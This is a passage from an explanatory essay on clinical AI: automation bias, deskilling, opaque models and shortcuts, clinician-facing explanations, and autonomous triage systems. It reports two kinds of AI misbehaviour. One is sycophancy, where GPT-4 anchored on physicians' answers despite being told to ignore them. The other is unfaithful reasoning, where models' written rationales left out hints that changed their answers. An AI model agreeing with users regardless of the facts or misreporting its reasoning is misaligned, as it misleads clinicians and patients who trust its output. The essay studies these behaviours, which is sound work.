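Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These figures compare radiologists' accuracy with correct and wrong suggestions, though people often quote them as a fall in accuracy caused by AI. As noted in Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not measure how the radiologists would have done without any suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway.

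That missing baseline can matter a great deal. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed the doctor its suggested diagnoses in only 140. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations where they could see it and 38.8% where they couldn't. Most of the apparent obedience was therefore the doctor and the software making the same mistake separately. The other 17 percentage points may be automation bias, but the uncertainty range is −3 to 37 points.

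The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. But the cases were deliberately difficult, the unaided doctors could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. In the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant. The researchers judged difficulty by how well the unaided doctors had done, so chance probably explains some of that drop.

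Other experiments did compare wrong advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, describes a randomized trial in which physicians showed automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. Training may not prevent this. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that in a similar trial in Pakistan in 2025, wrong advice still misled physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy.

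Rosbach's team used a real model with the errors it naturally made. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with the model's estimates shown. In 7% of the assisted readings, an expert who had been on the right side of the 25% threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong estimate. Earlier studies in other specialties found rates of 6% to 11%. Limiting the experts' time on half of the images did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates worse, and the experts relied more on the model. Some of the reversals would have happened anyway, because people seldom give exactly the same estimate twice. No group repeated the task without the model, so it is unclear how many.

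Willingness to change an answer is often good. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. The physicians answered four questions, saw advice from GPT-4 after each, and could then change their answers. Their scores rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. Any aversion they had to algorithms was evidently not strong enough to stop them from revising their answers.

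That study used only one case, though, and much of the gain came from one question. Only 12% of the physicians initially sent the patient to the emergency department, as GPT-4 recommended, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. When the researchers repeated the same prompt in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead. Physicians that open to advice would presumably have followed that recommendation too.

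People can also adjust their trust sensibly. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 94 radiographers and students a model that had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 hospital examinations. Participants' trust in the model fell during the study, although each saw only three examinations. Because the model was wrong 43% of the time, this loss of trust was reasonable and not a case of algorithm aversion.

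Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in the main part of their test. If very experienced radiologists kept the accuracy shown in the table, they would grade about 71% of mammograms correctly with that system, and about 80% with one that was wrong only 5% of the time. But they might be less accurate on the second system's wrong suggestions, because people who rarely see a tool fail have less reason to check it. An experiment with many planted errors therefore exaggerates how often automation bias does harm in a clinic, but may underestimate how likely a radiologist is to accept any particular error. Radiologists may also be less careful in an experiment than at work, because a simulated tool puts no patient at risk.

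Most of these experiments were also short. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of people working with algorithms, only 51 of which examined how behaviour changes with repeated use. A doctor in her third year with a tool may trust it much more than she did at first, or she may have stopped reading its alerts.

### Who should go first

If doctors are drawn towards the first answer they see, they should do better by forming their own view first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* with 70 US physicians. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 customised for the task. One group saw the model's diagnoses and next steps before answering. The other group wrote down their own answers first, then pasted them into the system with the case. Both groups could then see a comparison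 of the physician's and the model's answers, with points of agreement and criticisms of each diagnosis.

| | Physician first | Model first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 82% | 85% |
| Average time per case | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |
| All three of the physician's diagnoses were on the model's list | 48% | 3% |
| All of the physician's next steps were on the model's list | 52% | 24% |

Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, so the model helped in either order. The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the physicians who saw the model's answer first did 8.9 points better (uncertainty range 1 to 16).

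This is evidence against the advice to think first, but the model was usually right. Alone, it scored at least as well as either group did using it, so moving towards its answer generally improved scores. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order protects better when the model is wrong. Reading the model's view second sometimes did harm. In that group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

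In the last two rows of the table, which come from a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list was much more likely to contain all of the physician's diagnoses when she went first. The researchers had told the model to disregard her answers, but it apparently anchored on them anyway. Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" may just get her own opinion back.

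It is therefore probably best for the doctor and the model to work separately and compare their answers afterwards. She writes down her diagnosis, gives the model only the facts of the case in a new conversation, and shares her diagnosis after it has answered. With images, she finishes her own search before turning on the software's marks, which also helps her catch findings the software missed. The exception is an emergency such as a stroke, where the minutes an early alert can save matter more than her independent judgment.

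### A procedure for one case

The steps below follow an invented patient, a 66-year-old man who has had a new headache for two weeks.

1. **Commit to a provisional list.** Before opening the model's output, the doctor writes down tension headache and sinus infection. She adds a slow bleed inside the skull, which is unlikely but too dangerous to miss.
2. **Read the output.** The model puts giant cell arteritis first. This is an inflammation of the arteries that can suddenly blind a patient, and she hadn't thought of it.
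3. **Name the finding that would separate the two views.** Pain in the jaw when chewing is fairly common in arteritis and rare with a tension headache. A blood test for inflammation is also usually abnormal in arteritis.
4. **Look for it.** She asks, and he says that his jaw has been aching at meals. She sends the blood test, which shows marked inflammation, so she starts steroids that day to protect his sight and arranges a biopsy.
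5. **Record why she followed or refused the advice.** "Model suggested arteritis. Jaw pain on questioning, inflammation on blood test. Treated, biopsy booked."

The third step matters most because it replaces the question of whom to believe with a question about the patient. Suppose the doctor gave arteritis a 5% chance after reading the output, and jaw pain has a likelihood ratio of 4. The man's "yes" raises the odds from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%. A "no" would have changed the odds much less, since many patients with arteritis have no jaw pain. A normal blood test would be much stronger evidence against the disease than a "no", so she should order the test whatever he says about his jaw.

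The finding should also be one the model hasn't already used, or the doctor will count it twice. If no quick finding can distinguish between the two views, the doctor has to compare the harms of being wrong in each direction, and she may want a colleague's opinion.

A doctor who has to write down her reasons only when she overrules a model has an incentive to go along with it, like the endocrinologist who faced extra paperwork and blame for rejecting a cancer warning. Having her record her reasons whether she accepts or rejects the model's recommendation removes some of that incentive. The notes also help the hospital work out whether its doctors' review does more good than harm.

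Sánchez proposes a similar habit, in which the clinician forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement between the two. He presents this as a framework, and nobody has shown that it helps patients.

### What speaks against it

The main objection to going first is that it takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who went first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and no longer looked like chance. At those rates, a doctor who sees 25 patients a day would need 24 to 38 extra minutes. The pathology experiment suggests that people rely most on a model when they are rushed, so doctors are likely to skip the procedure on busy days, when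 they most need it.

The full procedure is therefore useful mainly when the doctor and the model disagree about something that would change the patient's care. She can only notice a disagreement if she has a view of her own, so the first step is still necessary, but it can be one line in the notes. When they agree and the next test would expose a mistake anyway, she can usually move on.

Another objection is that people defend a diagnosis once they have committed to it. The physicians in the chest-pain study committed to answers before they saw the advice and still changed many of them, so the effect doesn't seem strong when the advice is persuasive. It may be stronger for a doctor who has already told the patient the diagnosis, which is a good reason to read the model's output before that conversation. Disagreements between the doctor and the model also lead to tests, and if the model suggests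 rare diseases too often, many of these tests will be useless unless the doctor keeps to her testing threshold.

### Whether doctors lose skill

Checking a model's advice depends on skills that doctors may lose if they stop practising them. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy centres in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Sánchez reports that in colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards.

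Van Zyl calls this the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can weaken unaided performance. That is too strong for a before-and-after study, because other changes at the same centres, such as different patients or busier doctors, could have lowered the rate. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a comment from February 2026, advises caution about the finding, and Sánchez treats it as a signal to investigate further.

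A Norwegian trial has since tested the same idea more directly and found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

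| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the doctors stopped using it, neither group was clearly better or worse at finding polyps than before. For all 13 doctors together, the odds of finding a polyp were 5% lower after AI than before it, with an uncertainty range from 18% lower to 11% higher. In Poland the odds fell by about 27%, and a loss that large would probably have shown up in Norway.

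The trial does not rule out a smaller loss, or a loss of a different kind. It did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so the doctors could have become worse at spotting those. The inexperienced doctors were still learning over roughly two years, and this could have hidden a decline. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors had gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have depended on it. The two studies show that loss of skill is plausible and worth watching for, but not that it is common.

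The most useful safeguard is to keep measuring how doctors perform without the model. Sánchez recommends measuring performance both with and without AI, which a department could do by scheduling regular sessions without it. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing when each doctor gains and loses access to a tool, to separate changes in skill from other changes over time.

One doctor's figures will rarely be enough to detect a decline. A department would need about 820 colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. In Norway, one experienced doctor's rate dropped from 36.1% to 28.5% and another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, while the group's average barely changed.

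Trainees need more protection than experienced doctors because they may never learn to diagnose unaided. Van Zyl warns that trainees who rely on AI suggestions too early stop forming their own hypotheses. Writing a provisional list before opening the output also gives them practice at making a diagnosis, so a supervisor should insist on it even when the model is more accurate than the trainee. The supervisor can then go through the original list with the trainee to see what she can do unaided, which her final answer no longer shows.

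## Judging an output whose reasoning cannot be followed

A doctor who disagrees with a model will want to know why it gave that answer. Often she can't find out, because many medical models are opaque, meaning a user cannot follow or check the steps from input to output. Some models come with an explanation, but it may not describe how the model actually reached its answer.

### Three kinds of opacity

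Some models are too complex to follow. A neural network that reads chest X-rays may have millions of parameters, and a doctor who could see them all still couldn't say what in the image produced the answer "pneumonia". She can't tell whether the model responds to the disease or to something that happened to accompany it in the training data.

Other models are opaque because their makers keep them secret. The formula may be simple, but the doctor doesn't know its inputs, which patients' data it came from or how the developer defined the illness. For example, a doctor who didn't know that her antibiotic order could raise the first Epic model's score might take the rise as independent support for her suspicion. Disclosure would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help with a model that is too complex to follow.

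A language model's written rationale may not describe what produced its answer, even though the plain English makes the reasoning seem easy to follow. A doctor can check each reason, find it medically sound, and still not know that the answer depended on something missing from the rationale.

### The model that scored asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a US project compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients.

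*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. Another program in the project produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

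The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also got more intensive treatment, for example, a network might advise sending them home too.

Caruana and colleagues went back to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a type of model that people can read, called a generalized additive model. It calculates a risk score as a sum:

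risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(heart rate) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve that shows how one input raises or lowers the score, and a few terms cover pairs of inputs. A doctor can look at every curve and flatten or redraw one that makes no medical sense. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with the last two conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

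Treatment affects the data in other ways. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* reports that in pneumonia records from 1989, the risk of death jumped at certain levels of blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Without treatment, the risk would probably rise smoothly, so the jumps suggest that doctors changed treatment at those levels.

Caruana points out in the 2022 slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the original model still suits a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they usually get. But it needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide what care to give.

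### Shortcuts in images and text

The asthma pattern involved a real disease. Some models instead learn shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but have no medical connection to it.

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, and the networks often did worse on images from a hospital that had not supplied training data. The networks could also identify the hospital an X-ray came from almost perfectly. About 34% of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, against about 1% from another, so the hospital was a good predictor of the diagnosis. A model can also identify the machine that took an image, as the hip-fracture model apparently did. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes how a model could label images from an intensive-care X-ray machine high-risk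 whatever they showed, because that machine scanned mostly high-risk patients.

In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues found the same weakness in models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. According to *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, they investigated the models with heat maps and other after-the-fact methods. The models relied partly on text markers near the edge of the image and on the patient's position, and they too lost accuracy at new hospitals.

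An invented example shows why such a model passes its developer's tests. Suppose a developer has 5,000 X-rays from an intensive care machine, 40% of them with pneumonia, and 5,000 from an outpatient machine, 2% with pneumonia. A model that detects only which machine was used, and scores every intensive care image higher than every outpatient image, has an AUC of 0.79 even though it uses no information about the lungs. Testing it on images held back from training gives the same result, because those images come from the same two machines. At a hospital with only one machine, every patient gets the same score and the AUC falls to 0.5.

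Models also learn shortcuts from data other than X-rays. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes an intensive care model that treated a visit from a priest as a strong predictor of death, so its predictions would change if the hospital's chaplains changed their routine. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that a model associated blue and purple ink on the skin with cancer, because dermatologists often mark a lesion before a biopsy. The researchers confirmed this by adding ink dots to pictures of plain skin.

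Language models also use shortcuts. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites an experiment in which models given only the answer options for multiple-choice medical questions chose the right one more often than chance, apparently from patterns in the options. When the researchers removed the options and asked for a written answer, performance fell by an average of 39%.

Shortcuts may also be one reason a model does worse for some groups. Lab Manager's *AI Medical Image Analyses Can Be Biased* reports that most of a set of chest X-ray models differed in accuracy between men and women, and between Black and white patients. The models could also predict sex, race and age from the X-ray, so they could have used these traits as shortcuts.

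### How explanations are made and what they can show

A heat map colours the parts of an image that affected the output most. One way to make it is to cover a small patch of the image, record how far the model's score falls, and repeat this for every patch. Another, called Grad-CAM, calculates how strongly the score depends on each region of the network's internal version of the image.

If a saliency map highlights a text marker in the corner of an X-ray, the model is probably using a shortcut. A highlighted patch over the lower left lung is much harder to interpret, since the model may have responded to fluid, a rib or a tube. A map also can't pinpoint a shortcut that affects the whole image, such as the contrast typical of one scanner.

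Feature attributions divide a prediction among its inputs. The usual method, based on Shapley values from game theory, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the effect of each. Suppose a model gives a typical patient a 10% risk of pneumonia. For one woman, it predicts 14% from her fever alone, 20% from her low oxygen alone, and 30% from both. Fever adds 4 percentage points when it comes first and 10 when it comes second, so its share is 7. Low oxygen adds 10 when it comes first and 16 when it comes second, so its share is 13. The two shares add up to the full rise of 20 points.

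These shares describe the model, not the patient's body. For the pneumonia networks, an attribution would have correctly shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but treating patients on that basis would have been dangerous. Attributions are more useful for checking a model over many patients. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests looking for inputs such as race or age that have too much influence overall, and comparing the main inputs behind correct predictions with those behind wrong ones.

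A written rationale is text that a language model generates to accompany an answer, which sometimes comes from a different model. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used an image network to diagnose skin conditions and OpenAI's GPT-4V to explain the network's predictions. When the network misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V justified the diagnosis by citing a standard sign of melanoma, a mismatch between the two halves of the mole. GPT-4V could not determine which features of the image had led to the network's diagnosis.

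Even when the same model produces both the answer and the rationale, the rationale may leave out something that influenced the answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to general-knowledge questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. The written reasoning included the hint in about a quarter of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Neither model is current and the questions were not clinical cases. But in a clinic, a referral letter that suggests lupus could similarly lead a model to answer "lupus" with a rationale that lists only the rash and the joint pain.

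### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps would protect clinicians from a bad model. The researchers gave 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients whose lungs were failing, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased models, one of which predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map for each prediction.

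| | Change in accuracy, no heat map | Change in accuracy, with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73%. With the biased models, the heat maps recovered about 2 points, with an uncertainty range from 3 points worse to 7 points better. They may have helped a little, but they did not solve the problem. Yet some of the maps showed the bias. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that in patients over 80 the maps highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of age and not of pneumonia.

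Written rationales have had mixed results. In a study by Xu and colleagues, reported in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (August 2026), plain AI predictions raised physicians' accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, and predictions with language-model explanations raised it by 17.7. The 153 primary care physicians were diagnosing skin conditions from photographs, and without help they named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases. The 8-point gap between predictions with and without explanations was not statistically significant. Its uncertainty range ran from 4 points in favour of the explanations to 21 points against them, so the study doesn't show that explanations did harm.

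Xu and colleagues also concluded that physicians resisted the model's errors, because wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since the physicians were right only about one time in nine and their accuracy could not fall much. The comparison with medical students is more persuasive, because the students did the same task and were more likely to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. The rationales had one benefit for the physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI.

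Rationales were persuasive to members of the public trying to tell melanoma from a harmless mole. With a rationale, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the model was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong, compared with 8.6 and 14.6 for a plain prediction. A rationale therefore added 4.8 points to the benefit of a correct prediction and 6.5 to the harm from a wrong one. By this arithmetic, rationales improve on plain predictions on average only if the model is right more than about 58% of the time, and the model in the study was right 83% of the time.

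The best evidence in favour of rationales comes from radiology. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 cases, with different kinds of advice from GPT-4 or none. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis. The second difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and background. The step-by-step advice was also right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the plain advice, so part of the gain may have come from a better answer rather than the explanation.

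A rationale may help more when the reader can check it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested people on non-medical puzzles. On visual puzzles, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding its explanation raised confidence but not accuracy. On verbal logic questions, where a reader can test each step against the text, people who saw explanations got 72.5% right, against 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. The groups were small, and even with explanations people corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors. Still, the difference in how easily reasoning can be checked would explain why a radiologist can use reasoning that refers to the patient's written history, while a family doctor gets little from a description of an ambiguous rash.

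References to sources ought to be the easiest explanations to check, but they protect a patient only if the doctor reads the cited passage and asks whether it supports the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with help from a language model that cited passages, without being told that some of the answers and citations were wrong. The model improved their accuracy overall but also led them to rely on wrong answers.

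### Should hospitals use models they cannot read?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She said an after-the-fact explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model, because an explanation that was could replace the model. She also argued that readable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data are a table of meaningful measurements.

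The work of Caruana and colleagues supports her on accuracy. The figures are AUCs.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (readable) | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model with pairs (readable) | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable model matched the best opaque one on both tasks. But the old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on these pneumonia records. Their large advantage, 0.86 against 0.77, was on a different dataset, so this result doesn't show that a readable model would have closed that gap. Rudin's claim is also much harder to defend for scans, where the inputs are millions of pixels and no single pixel means anything. Her group has built image models that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, but a doctor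 still has to judge what each part and its example have in common.

The philosopher Alex John London, of Carnegie Mellon University, took the opposite view in the same year. *The Role of Machine Learning in Spine Surgery* quotes his summary of the complaint that machine learning's methods seem "atheoretical, associanist, and opaque". He replied that much of medicine is like that too. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure how lithium steadies mood. Medical theories have often turned out to be wrong, so London thinks a doctor should care more about whether a tool has proved accurate than whether anyone can explain it.

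The comparison with drugs is a good one, but it sets a high standard. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, while a model's accuracy can change with the scanner, so it needs local validation. More importantly, drug trials measure what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas most tests of models measure only whether the predictions came true. The asthma model would have passed such a test. Suppose, with invented figures, that 8% of asthma patients with pneumonia die when they get intensive care and 25% die at home. The model predicts 8% and looks perfectly calibrated, because the patients in the test records got intensive care and 8% of them died. If a hospital relied on that prediction to send such patients home, 25% would die.

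A trial of sending patients home on the model's advice might not expose the danger. London could reply that it would, and that a model should be proved for the specific use a hospital intends. But if 5% of 1,000 patients in the trial had asthma, sending all 50 home would cause about eight extra deaths. With an overall death rate of 11%, about 110 people would die anyway, and the extra eight might go unnoticed unless someone examined the asthma patients separately. A doctor reading the curves would have seen the problem before anyone went home. This seems the strongest reason to prefer a readable model where one is available.

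Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam agree with Rudin about after-the-fact explanations but draw a different conclusion. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they argue that doctors can't use such explanations to decide whether to trust a particular output. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, and the doctor supplies a plausible reason why. The three researchers want hospitals to rely on thorough testing instead, and to leave explanations mainly to the people who develop and audit models. Their position conflicts with FDA guidance because, as Malcom and Smith note, the FDA asks developers to make a model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review.

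Jabbour's trial fits Ghassemi and colleagues' argument well, as do the results for the public in Xu's study, which Ghassemi co-authored. The experiments on radiologists and on verbal logic count against rejecting explanations altogether. Their case for using explanations to audit models also holds up. DeGrave's team used explanations to find shortcuts, and the researchers who suspected the ink marks tested their suspicion by changing the images. In both cases a specialist had time to study many outputs, but a doctor seeing one patient does not have that time.

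For a risk score built from a table of measurements, a hospital should ask for a readable model first and expect the vendor to justify anything else. For images and free text, it will usually have to accept an opaque model, and should ask for evidence of how using the model affects patients, not just how accurate its predictions are.

### What a clinician can check from outside

A doctor can learn a good deal about an output without knowing how the model produced it. One of the seven questions in *From Algorithm to Bedside* is whether the developers studied patients like hers, in a similar setting. Testing a skin model on adults in specialist clinics doesn't establish how well it works for a toddler in general practice. She should also check that the model's possible answers include the disease she suspects.

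Next, she should check what data the model received. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as 0, because the database used that value whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it. A model trained on such data may treat a missing heart rate as normal. If a patient's pulse is 150 and the nurse has not yet entered it, the risk score could be far too low. If the model is secret, the hospital should at least insist on a list of its inputs.

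A doctor can sometimes test whether a model's answer stays the same when she changes something that shouldn't matter. With a photograph, she can take another from a slightly different angle, before anyone marks the skin. With a language model, she can start a new conversation, put the findings in a different order and leave out the previous doctor's guess. If the diagnosis changes, she should give it very little weight. To test a rationale, she can change something that should matter. If the stated reason for suspecting a clot is a swollen calf, she can leave the swelling out of the description and ask again. An equally confident answer suggests that the swelling was not the reason, although the other findings may have been enough by themselves.

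Software built into a scanner or a health record rarely allows this, so the hospital's informatician may have to run the changes on a batch of old cases. The hospital can test its staff in a similar way. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled the explanations for suggested insulin doses to see how clinicians would respond. Clinicians who are just as confident when the explanations are shuffled are not really reading them.

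A stable answer can still be wrong, since the asthma model would have given the same bad advice every time. The last check is therefore a test that doesn't use the same information as the model. For the mole, that test is a biopsy, which shows whether it is cancer regardless of the ink in the photograph. A second AI reading the same photograph may respond to the ink too, and so may a colleague who knows why someone drew the circle.

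## Letting a model settle some cases on its own

Some health services now let a model settle part of a caseload without a clinician seeing the cases or checking the output. These are usually the cases where an error is least likely, and clinicians handle the rest. How safe this is depends on which cases the service leaves to the model and on whether anyone would find out about a mistake.

### Two thresholds on one score

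The simplest way to divide a caseload is to set two cut-offs on the model's risk estimate. The model reports cases below the lower cut-off as normal and refers patients above the upper one for further tests. A clinician decides the cases in between.

The right cut-offs depend on what each outcome costs. Call the harm of a missed disease M, the harm of a needless referral F, and the cost of a clinician's review R. At a probability of disease p, closing the case without review does p × M of harm on average, so it is better than review only if

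p < R / M

Referring the patient without review does (1 − p) × F of harm on average, so it is better than review only if

p > 1 − R / F

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the same logic in 1970 for machines that recognise patterns. It assumes that the clinician gets the answer right, which is slightly optimistic. Suppose we weight a needless CT scan 5 times as heavily as a radiologist's reading, and a missed disease 200 times as heavily. The cut-offs for the probability of disease are then 0.5% and 80%. The table shows what might happen to 10,000 chest X-rays under this rule. The weights and counts are invented.

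| Model's risk estimate | What happens | X-rays | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Model reports "normal" | 4,000 | 8 |
| 0.5% to 80% | Radiologist reads the X-ray | 5,700 | 222 |
| Above 80% | Model refers the patient for a CT scan | 300 | 270 |

The radiologist has 43% fewer X-rays to read, and the hospital accepts 8 missed cases in return, some of which she would have missed too. The rule only works if the model's predicted risks are calibrated.

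The model's decision is final mostly when it calls an X-ray normal, because patients it refers get a CT scan, which will usually reveal a false alarm. Most X-rays in this example are normal, so these cases also account for nearly all the saving, and a hospital that automated only the referrals would gain little.

### Learning when to defer

Fixed cut-offs don't reflect how accurate clinicians are on different kinds of case. In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published CoDoC, a program that learns when to defer to a clinician from the past performance of the model and the clinicians. For each past case, it needs the model's score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis, but not the image. It compares how often the model and the clinicians were right at each level of the score, and defers where the clinicians did better. Suppose radiologists correctly read 88%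 of past mammograms with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and the model 75%. CoDoC would then send new mammograms in that range to a radiologist.

Dvijotham and colleagues calculated from past UK mammograms that CoDoC would have produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers, without missing more cancers, and would have cut the radiologists' work by 66%. But this was a simulation that used readings from radiologists who had seen the full mix of cases. Radiologists who get only the cases a model can't settle may be more careful or more tired, and we can't tell which from past readings.

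Newer work deals with information that arrives gradually. *DoC* (Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh, 2026) trains a language model to follow the conversation around a patient in an emergency. At each point, the model either names a diagnosis or waits for more information. Training penalized a wrong diagnosis more than never giving one, and penalized a premature diagnosis even if it was correct. The model's first diagnosis was right 76.7% of the time in 60 simulated ambulance calls and 51.2% of the time in recorded history-taking examinations. The researchers intend the system to assist a crew, and its error rates are too high for it to safely do more.

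### Four systems and their evidence

The systems already in use have simpler rules. They differ a good deal in how much they settle.

| System | What the software settles | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore (eye disease in people with diabetes) | The patient needs no referral and should return in a year | Positive results go to an eye specialist, and staff retake poor photographs or refer the patient |
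| ChestLink (chest X-rays) | The X-ray is normal | Every X-ray it isn't highly confident about goes to a radiologist |
| DERM (skin lesions) | The lesion is harmless and no dermatologist needs to see it | Suspicious lesions, and those it can't assess, go to a dermatologist |
| Transpara, in the Swedish MASAI trial (mammograms) | Whether one radiologist or two will read the mammogram | Radiologists decide whether to call the woman back |

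Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the pivotal trial of IDx-DR in 2018. Staff at ten US primary care sites took the photographs. The reference standard was a specialist reading centre's grading of more detailed images of the same eyes. Among 819 people with diabetes, the software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Both figures exceeded the preset minimums of 85% and 82.5%. About 4% of participants got no result because their photographs weren't good enough.

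About one person in eight with the disease therefore got an "all clear". That miss rate would be unacceptable for a stroke, but diabetic eye disease usually progresses slowly, the patient is due for another test in a year, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination at all. The trial did not measure whether the software saved anyone's sight. Abràmoff also founded the company that makes the software.

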